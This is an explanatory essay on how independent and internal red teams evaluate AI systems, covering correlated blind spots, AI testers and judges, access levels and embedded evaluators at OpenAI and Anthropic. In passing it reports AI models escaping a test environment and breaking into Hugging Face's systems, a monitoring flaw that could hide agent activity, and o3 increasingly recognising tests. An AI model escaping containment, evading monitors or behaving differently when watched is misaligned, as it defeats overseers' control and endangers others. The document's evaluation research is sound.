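Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts to preserve themselves and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it also raised some concerns. OpenAI acknowledges that Anthropic found room for improvement, and says it is working on misuse and flattery, among other areas.

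A rival has a good deal of technical independence, but its tests may be best suited to its own products. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed to Claude models conversations that its red teamers had devised to break OpenAI's models. The Claude models did well, but OpenAI points out that they could have had other weaknesses that these conversations would not reveal. For one of the jailbreak tests, OpenAI chose questions about topics that its own policies prohibit. The answers about racism covered segregation laws and propaganda, with disclaimers, and another company might reasonably see them as history lessons.

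Rivals also have interests of their own. OpenAI sells products that compete with Claude, so it could gain customers by making Claude look unsafe. But Anthropic was testing OpenAI's models at the same time, which gave both companies a reason to be polite. In one case, OpenAI corrected an error that had worked in its favour. Its automatic scoring made the Claude models look worse than o3 and o4-mini on a jailbreak test, but staff who read the answers found that scoring mistakes accounted for most of the difference. The scorer had often counted tactful refusals as failures, and did so more often with Claude.

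It is hard to tell how much OpenAI learned from outside testing of its models. OpenAI says that its own tests had already shown similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. By its account, the new parts were mainly tests in less usual areas, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". The internal team may have been doing a good job, but a company also has a reason to say that it already knew about its problems, and OpenAI's post doesn't list which flaws it had found beforehand.

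A tester that relies on a competitor's permission also can't be sure of being able to repeat its tests. On 1 August, a few weeks before the results of the joint exercise came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its programming interface. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using its coding tool while testing GPT-5, in breach of its terms of service. According to TechBriefly, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the cutoff had nothing to do with the joint exercise.

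### Comparing teams on the same system

Suppose the pharmacy assistant's internal red team finds fifty flaws in six months, and an outside team then finds five in the two weeks before release. The outsiders may be worse at finding flaws, but they also had less time, probably saw less of the system, and started after the developer had fixed the easy problems. Their five flaws might even be ones that no insider would have found.

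To measure the effect of independence alone, two equally skilled teams would have to test the same version of a system with the same access and the same number of hours. In real cases, several of these factors differ at once.

Outside evaluators usually get access to a model late, which limits what they can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. They could not catch problems that arose earlier, while the developer was using the model internally. Apollo wants AI companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about timing holds either way.

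Outsiders also tend to have less access. OpenAI said the joint exercise should not be treated as an exact comparison because access differed and the company was more familiar with its own models.

Selection can bias outside findings in either direction. A developer that chooses its outside testers may avoid the toughest ones. Outsiders who choose what to test tend to study well-known models, and they have more reason to publish when they find something dramatic. Outside testers may also have different skills from the developer's own. The US government testers who found security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, had specialist expertise as well as independence.

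Some comparisons avoid part of the problem by having two groups judge the same thing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by two of its own researchers and one by METR, so readers can see where insiders and outsiders disagree about the same argument. But both groups were reviewing a report Anthropic wrote, so their reviews can't show what each would have found starting from scratch.

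Research on credit ratings comes closer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one rating agency. One team had a business role, and the other monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately, and the gap between the teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades. A developer might therefore get some of the benefits of independence by keeping an in-house red team away from the people who sell the product. In another 2011 study, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

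Researchers could compare AI red teams by planting a flaw in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know about it to investigate. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could check whether each team had found it. Researchers could give a similar model to an internal team and an outside team, with equal time and access.

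It would be hard to give the internal team a fair chance to use what it knows. Staff who planted the flaw couldn't take part, but staff who hadn't worked on training the model would lack the inside knowledge that is supposed to be their advantage.

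## What happens when testers share the same blind spots?

A developer that can afford both an internal and an outside red team will probably use both, and then it matters how many flaws both teams miss. Suppose the pharmacy assistant has 100 flaws and each team, working alone, would miss half. If the second team also missed half of the flaws the first team missed, 25 would remain. The real number is usually higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other.

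The figure of 25 assumes that the teams are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one team missed a flaw doesn't help you predict whether the other did. Statistical independence has little to do with independence from the developer. Two teams with different employers and no contact can still miss the same flaws if their members had the same training.

### Why a second team adds less than expected

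Let q be the chance that a team misses a particular flaw. Suppose the developer hires a team of security engineers, and the assistant has 100 flaws. Fifty are easy for the engineers to find, such as revealing its hidden instructions to anyone who asks, and q is 0.1 for each of these. The other 50 involve medicine, such as the default weight of 70 kilograms, and q is 0.9 for each. On average, the team misses five easy flaws and 45 medical ones, or 50 in total.

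Now a second team of security engineers tests the assistant separately. The chance that both teams miss a given easy flaw is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and for a hard flaw it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. On average, both teams miss 0.5 easy flaws and 40.5 hard ones, which leaves 41 flaws undetected instead of 25.

In general, the share of flaws that two similar teams both miss is the average of q², which works out as:

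mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

The variance measures how much q differs from flaw to flaw. Here every q is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and the total is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Anyone who assumes independence counts only the 0.25. Since a variance can't be negative, this assumption nearly always makes two similar teams look better than they are, and never worse.

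Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for a different problem. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program.

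Teams who never speak to each other can still have linked results. For any one flaw, their results are independent. But nobody knows in advance which flaws are hard, and a miss by the first team suggests that the flaw is hard. Of the 50 flaws the first team misses, 45 are hard, so the second team will miss 82% of them on average, not 50%. Keeping the teams apart can stop them from copying each other, but it doesn't remove this link.

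Adding more teams of the same kind helps slowly. A third team of security engineers would reduce the remaining flaws from 41 to about 37, and ten teams would still leave about 17. If the teams missed flaws independently of one another, ten teams would almost certainly have found every flaw.

### When 27 people wrote the same program

Eckhardt and Lee had little data, but Knight and Leveson (1986) supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, as part of an imaginary missile-defence system. The students all worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

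Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

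About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

Students with different backgrounds made some of the same mistakes. Programs from the two universities failed on the same tests, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, which would leave the shared faults undetected.

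The experiment used one short program, and most of the people who wrote versions of it had under a year's experience outside their studies. The extra versions were still useful despite their shared faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups did worse than some single versions. A second team of security engineers also helps the pharmacy assistant's developer by raising the number of flaws found from 50 to 59, though the developer would be wrong to expect 75.

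### Teams with opposite weaknesses

Suppose the second team consists of children's nurses and hospital pharmacists instead. They miss each medical flaw with chance 0.1 and each security flaw with chance 0.9. On their own, they miss half of the flaws, just as the engineers do. But every flaw is now easy for one of the two teams to find. The chance that both teams miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so only nine flaws remain.

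Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover groups that use different methods. If the first team misses a flaw with chance q₁ and the second with chance q₂, then:

share missed by both = (mean of q₁ × mean of q₂) + covariance of q₁ and q₂

The covariance is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both teams, and negative if flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. For the engineers and the nurses it is −0.16, which lowers the 0.25 to 0.09. Most real pairs of teams probably fall between this pair and the two teams of engineers.

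Littlewood and colleagues had data from an experiment on railway signalling software that came close to testing this. Psychologists had noticed that people at signalling companies who read the code tended to find different faults from people who ran the program. They trained computer science students in one method or the other and gave them two programs, each containing eight faults copied from real ones. The results cover 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran the programs.

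Some faults were much easier to find with one method than another. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what share of the faults different pairs would miss.

| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
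|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second program | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

In both programs the mixed pair left the fewest faults undetected, even though the testers did worse on average than the checkers. In the second program it also did better than would be expected if the two people's misses were independent. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact figures don't mean much, and nobody actually worked in pairs. The researchers also chose faults that either method could find, so mixing may help more when one method can't find some of the flaws.

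A second team also has to be good at finding the flaws that the first team misses. A team of volunteers might miss 95% of the security flaws and 85% of the medical ones. Unlike the engineers, they are better at finding medical flaws than security flaws, but the two teams together would still miss 43 flaws, two more than a pair of engineering teams. The volunteers find slightly more medical flaws than the engineers do, but not enough to make up for how few flaws they find overall.

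It is also hard to know beforehand whether two teams have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming this for a real system, and concluded that engineers have to measure how much failures overlap. Red team members with different job titles may still try the same attacks.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two teams have tested the same system, researchers can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws are left, though the estimate may be unreliable. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches 50, marks them and puts them back. If ten of the next 50 fish caught have marks, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so there are about 250.

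For flaws, the first team's finds are the marked fish. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the share of them that the first team also found should roughly equal the first team's share of the total:

overlap ÷ second team's finds = first team's finds ÷ total flaws

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

total flaws = first team's finds × second team's finds ÷ overlap

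The table applies the formula to the pharmacy assistant, which has 100 flaws. Each team finds 50 of them, so the estimate is always 2,500 divided by the overlap.

| Pair of teams | Found by both | Found by at least one | Actually remaining | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically independent | 25 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Two similar teams | 41 | 59 | 41 | about 61 |
| Teams with opposite weaknesses | 9 | 91 | 9 | about 278 |

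The two teams of engineers found 41 of the same flaws because both teams find most of the easy ones. Together they have found 59 flaws, and the estimated total is 61, so they seem to have almost finished. In fact, another 41 flaws remain, nearly all of them medical. A developer who trusted the estimate could release the assistant believing that only about two flaws were left.

The engineers and nurses get the opposite error. Because they have only nine finds in common, the formula gives an estimate of 187 undiscovered flaws, when the true number is nine. The developer might delay the release for months to look for flaws that don't exist. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. If the teams happened to share seven finds instead of nine, the estimate would jump to 357.

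A large overlap can therefore mean that few flaws are left or that the teams are alike, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone. The developer could bring in a third team with a different background to find out. The nurses would find about 36 flaws that the two teams of engineers had missed, although the estimate was that only two remained. The developer could also plant some flaws and see how many the teams find, but this would reveal little about kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

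Before measuring the overlap between two teams' findings, someone has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. If one team reports that the assistant recommended an overdose for a newborn and the other reports that it assumes an adult's weight, these could count as one flaw or two. Merging findings more readily increases the overlap and makes the testing look more complete.

### AI systems as testers

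A developer can now run AI testers from several companies on the same product at low cost, but the testers may have too much in common to serve as independent teams. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies train them in similar ways.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the missile-defence program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of the 48 then passed all of a further million tests.

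When programs failed, they often failed together. Two or more failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages or agent systems did not eliminate shared failures. Among pairs of imperfect programs written in different languages, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same tests, as did 87 out of 158 pairs from different agent systems. Many of these programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

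As with the students' programs, voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 tests on average, and groups of three failed 131. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 tests. A majority vote easily overrules one bad program but not a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

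Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people taking an exam also fall for the same tempting ones. Comparing models with each other is more informative. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It applies the measure to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

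These studies are about writing code and answering exam questions, and AI has improved a great deal since Kim's and Goel's groups collected their data. Neither study measured whether AI testers miss the same flaws. But their results make it risky to assume that three testers from three leading companies will have different blind spots.

### AI systems as judges

Automated red teaming usually needs a judge as well as a tester. If a model sends the pharmacy assistant 10,000 questions, nobody will want to read all the answers, so another model flags the dangerous ones. Testing can then miss a flaw because the tester never triggers it or because the judge doesn't flag it.

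Suppose the judge also assumes that a patient weighs 70 kilograms unless told otherwise. It checks the assistant's dose, gets the same number and marks the answer as safe. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models to mark other models' exam answers without an answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. This effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge that would get a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake.

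Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that AI judges favour their own output. Goel and colleagues show that using a different model as the judge may not be enough to fix this. They had nine models mark free-text answers from a range of other models. One judge, the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

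All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for those models' accuracy. The study can't prove that the resemblance caused the higher marks. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without also changing its ability.

Exam questions have right answers, but a red team also has to judge which tests are worth running and which findings matter. Neither Kim's group nor Goel's examined that kind of work. A developer could check a model's judgement by giving it 100 pairs of proposed tests that experts had already judged and asking it to choose the better test in each pair. Random guesses would match the experts' choices about 50 times, give or take about ten, so a model that scored 58 might only be guessing.

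Letting one model both write and review a red team's report would be especially risky. If the model failed to recognise which flaw was most serious when writing the report, it may well make the same mistake when reviewing it. If it also favours its own output, it is even more likely to approve the report.

### What cheap repetition can and can't do

The case for AI testers is largely that they can produce more work at lower cost. Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of about 48 hours each reading the specification and writing and debugging the program, or roughly 1,300 hours for 27 programs. Shape of Code points out that this expense long discouraged engineers from writing the same program several times. Ron and colleagues were able to get 69 versions from AI agents, and they describe producing that many as cheap.

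Repetition can make up for a low success rate. Suppose an AI tester has the same strengths as the security engineers, so it has a 0.1 chance of finding each of the assistant's 50 medical flaws in any one run. After 20 separate runs, about six flaws would remain unfound, and after 50 runs, probably none. A developer might well run a program 50 times, though none would hire 50 teams of engineers.

Repeating a test helps only if the tester has some chance of finding the flaw. A model that never leaves out a patient's weight will never find a flaw that appears only when the weight is missing. The developer could give it new instructions or use a different model, but someone has to realise that this is necessary. Repetition doesn't help with a judge's blind spot either. If the judge assumes adult doses, it will keep passing dangerous answers however many the test produces.

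AI testers are therefore most useful where something other than a model's opinion can confirm the result. If the pharmacy assistant reveals a patient's record, a simple program can check the answer against the hospital's database. But it may take a specialist to decide whether a dose is dangerous, and specialists can't read every answer.

They can, however, check a sample. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors against verified answers, separately for each model it marks, because a judge may be reliable for one model and lenient towards another. Suppose an AI judge passes 10,000 of the assistant's answers, and a children's pharmacist re-marks 300 of them, chosen at random. If three contain dangerous doses, the best estimate is that about 100 of the 10,000 do. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 290.

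## How can a team gain inside knowledge and keep its independence?

An internal red team can ask an engineer why the pharmacy assistant recommended a certain dose, which an outside team usually can't do. The developer could give outsiders access, such as a login, a folder of documents or a desk, but it can also limit or withdraw that access.

### What distance costs

Some outside teams can use only the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of questions may leave the team with too few answers to estimate how often something goes wrong. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that even testers who see a model before its release tend to get too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for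 most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

In three weeks or less, a team can use its existing tools to find obvious flaws. It rarely has time to design a test specifically for the model, or to fix and rerun a test that didn't work. But if the team takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and customers may get a version the team never saw.

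Testing only the finished model leaves other gaps, because a team can't discover the procedures around a model by questioning it. Apollo Research points out in its post on embedded evaluators that many risks depend on these procedures, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

Outsiders may also find a flaw and misunderstand it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites research by Stephen Casper and others on testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Such testers may get the cause of a model's behaviour wrong because they don't know how the developer designed it. If the pharmacy assistant recommends an adult dose for a newborn, an outside team might conclude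 that the model knows too little about children's medicine. The developer could then train it on paediatric textbooks and leave the actual cause, the default weight of 70 kilograms, in place.

### Three levels of access

Developers and testers have no agreed way to describe how much access a test involved. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

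| Level | What the testers get | What they can conclude | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | The model's answers, and basic documents | That the flaws they found are real, but little about flaws they didn't find | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also some internal signals, the ability to train the model further on their own data, and details of the developer's own tests | More accurately what the model can do at worst, and how often it does it | A large jump in ability |
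| AL3 ("white-box") | Everything inside the model, and full records of its training data, tests and safeguards | The most accurate picture, including abilities that questions alone would miss | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives a fatal answer to a particular question one time in a thousand. A team with AL1 access that asks the question 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing that answer. A team with AL2 access can look at the probabilities the language model calculates for each word it might write next, so it could see that the fatal number had a small chance of appearing even if it never appeared.

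Information can be more useful to a red team than access to the model. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, in even the lowest level of disclosure. If an engineer wrote the default weight there, an outside team could find it by reading the prompt. If the model learned the default in training, the team would have to discover it by testing or by searching the training data, which is available only at the highest level.

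People already apply the scale differently. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues count access to the full reasoning as black-box access, but Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the three levels, place it at AL2. A report that gives only the level therefore leaves some doubt about what the testers saw.

The levels also say nothing about who controls the test or decides what to publish.

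### Why developers restrict access

Developers have some reasons other than hiding flaws to limit testers' access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside testing: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that persists when it shouldn't. They developed the list with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and testing organisations, and Google supported the project. The report also rates the severity of each risk for each kind of access, based on the participants' judgements about what could happen rather than on recorded incidents.

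The access that makes a test more accurate is often the most damaging if misused. A tester can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. Testers may need a version without safety training to see the worst a model can do, but that version could also help a malicious tester plan a cyberattack. People who test for several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

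The developer can reduce these risks without shutting testers out by keeping the model on its own servers, recording what testers do and giving them accounts that expire. But it can also use security as an excuse to turn down an awkward request, and outsiders can seldom tell whether security is the real reason.

Wider access doesn't guarantee a better test either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A team could spend a month in the developer's office reading documents the developer had chosen, then truthfully report that it had worked on site with confidential material. To judge the team's conclusions, a hospital would need to know what it tested, what it found, and what it asked for but didn't get.

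### Inspectors who stay on site

Testers who work in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, can study sensitive material without taking it away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this arrangement and looks to older industries for examples to follow.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The American banking regulator keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and American slaughterhouses can't produce meat for people unless a federal inspector is there. An inspector who is always on site can look into a problem as soon as it arises, check whether a repair still works six months later, and skip the weeks a visitor needs to learn how the place runs.

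Inspectors can lose their independence if they grow close to the people they inspect or hope to work for them one day. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and auditing as fields with rules on rotation or "cooling-off" periods. Rotation means replacing inspectors after a time, while a cooling-off period makes them wait before taking certain jobs. Some senior bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

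Rotation limits familiarity, while a cooling-off period weakens the incentive to please a future employer. Both are difficult in a field with few qualified people. Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and a ban on working for AI companies may put off good candidates. If an evaluation organisation has too few staff to rotate them, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer should review the findings from time to time.

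Cooling-off periods can help developers as well, if they also cover jobs with competitors. An engineer may be able to leave one AI company and go straight to a rival, so an embedded evaluator who has to wait a year could pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own staff.

Nuclear inspectors work for a regulator, an advantage that rotation and cooling-off rules can't supply. Evaluators embedded at AI companies are there because the company agreed to have them, and it may not invite them back if it dislikes their findings.

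### The first assessments inside AI companies

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitoring would probably miss it. METR called some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

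The second assessment followed an accident in July. AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate how the models had behaved. They planned to stay two days, but after early versions of their report raised further questions, OpenAI agreed to more visits, and they spent six days there in total.

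Being on site allowed the investigators to ask how OpenAI had put together the records they were reading, and to request a fuller set. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

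METR has also obtained inside information without placing staff in a company's office. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their internal uses of AI, and all four answered. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR could publish the report without the companies' approval, although it left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A questionnaire requires few resources, but the testers have to know what to ask. A question such as "What does your assistant assume when a user leaves something out?" would reveal the default weight if the person answering knew about it and was honest.

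Embedded evaluators can also examine versions of a model from partway through training. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It may also stop mentioning this possibility by release, and a team that sees only the finished model would then have no sign of the problem.

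### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove confidential or security-sensitive information from the team's reports, but not findings that were merely unflattering.

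On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedding.

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five conditions for such arrangements to be credible. Two of them, the evaluators' independence from AI companies and the use of several organisations with different expertise, would help decide who does the testing. The other three concern what happens after the evaluators start work.

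Transparency can help a team keep its independence. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms they work under, and to speak to the developer's board without anyone filtering what they say. The developer would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

Another condition is protection from retaliation. A company shouldn't sue evaluators for reaching an unwelcome conclusion by reasonable methods, and evaluators shouldn't lose their funding for it either. The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including access to data, tools, rooms and private conversations with staff.

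The letter's signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from organisations that hope to do this work, such as Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. The people from these organisations have an interest in generous terms, but they also know better than most which restrictions get in the way of a test.

### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have different terms and different degrees of independence.

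Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable.

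Apollo also faces an unusual restriction, quoted from its announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish something it learned by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer on the pharmacy assistant told an embedded evaluator that nobody had ever tested it on newborns. The engineer might be wrong, and the rule would stop the evaluator from publishing a rumour. But if the statement was true and hard to prove, the developer could keep it from being published by declining to confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

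METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. It agreed this scope with OpenAI but will set its own priorities within it, so it has a good deal of managerial independence.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is closest to a contracted team. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence of mind, but a company that has been a takeover target is an odd choice as an independent assessor.

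### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to find out whether its models deceive people, manipulate them or cheat at tasks.

The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, which is longer than the EU code's 20 working days, though it includes Christmas and New Year. A short stay leaves little time for Transluce's staff to grow attached to their hosts, but it also limits how much they can learn. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while writing its first report.

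For those six weeks, Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that normally only OpenAI's staff use, and read the models' full reasoning. It can see selected internal tests, many records of earlier test and training runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can also run some of its own tests, which protects its technical independence. But OpenAI selected the material, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

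Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. This limits Transluce's managerial independence, because an investigator who finds something odd may need the developer's permission to follow it up. In return, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend a stronger rule, under which the developer grants every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it shares with the evaluators.

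The clearest protection in the agreement is that Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't reward a favorable report with a fee. OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides the devices and workspace. That is hard to avoid when the models run on OpenAI's machines, but it means the number of tests Transluce can run depends partly on OpenAI.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can check for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are normal in sensitive workplaces. Countries, for example, must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites. Still, the power to reject staff limits Transluce's independence. A developer could cite confidentiality to reject a persistent critic, and other testers who hoped to take part might become more careful about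 what they say in public.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, which protects its independence, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this right is much broader than the open letter would allow. If the restrictions make a real difference to its conclusions, Transluce is allowed to say so publicly, but readers still wouldn't know what was missing.

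The tightest limit is on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can test at least one of them but can't publish any results about it. If Transluce found that an internal model often deceived its users, the public report would have to leave that out. Risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, and the models behind the Hugging Face incident were running inside OpenAI at the time.

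The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This protects Transluce from a manager who would rather hide a problem. How much it protects the public depends on whether the committee is willing and able to overrule the company's executives.

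Together, the terms give Transluce strong financial independence and reasonable technical independence, but only partial managerial independence. OpenAI has less control over Transluce's conclusions than over what Transluce can examine and how much of the evidence it can show.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Much of the criticism is about how freely the organisations can talk to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to do so. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

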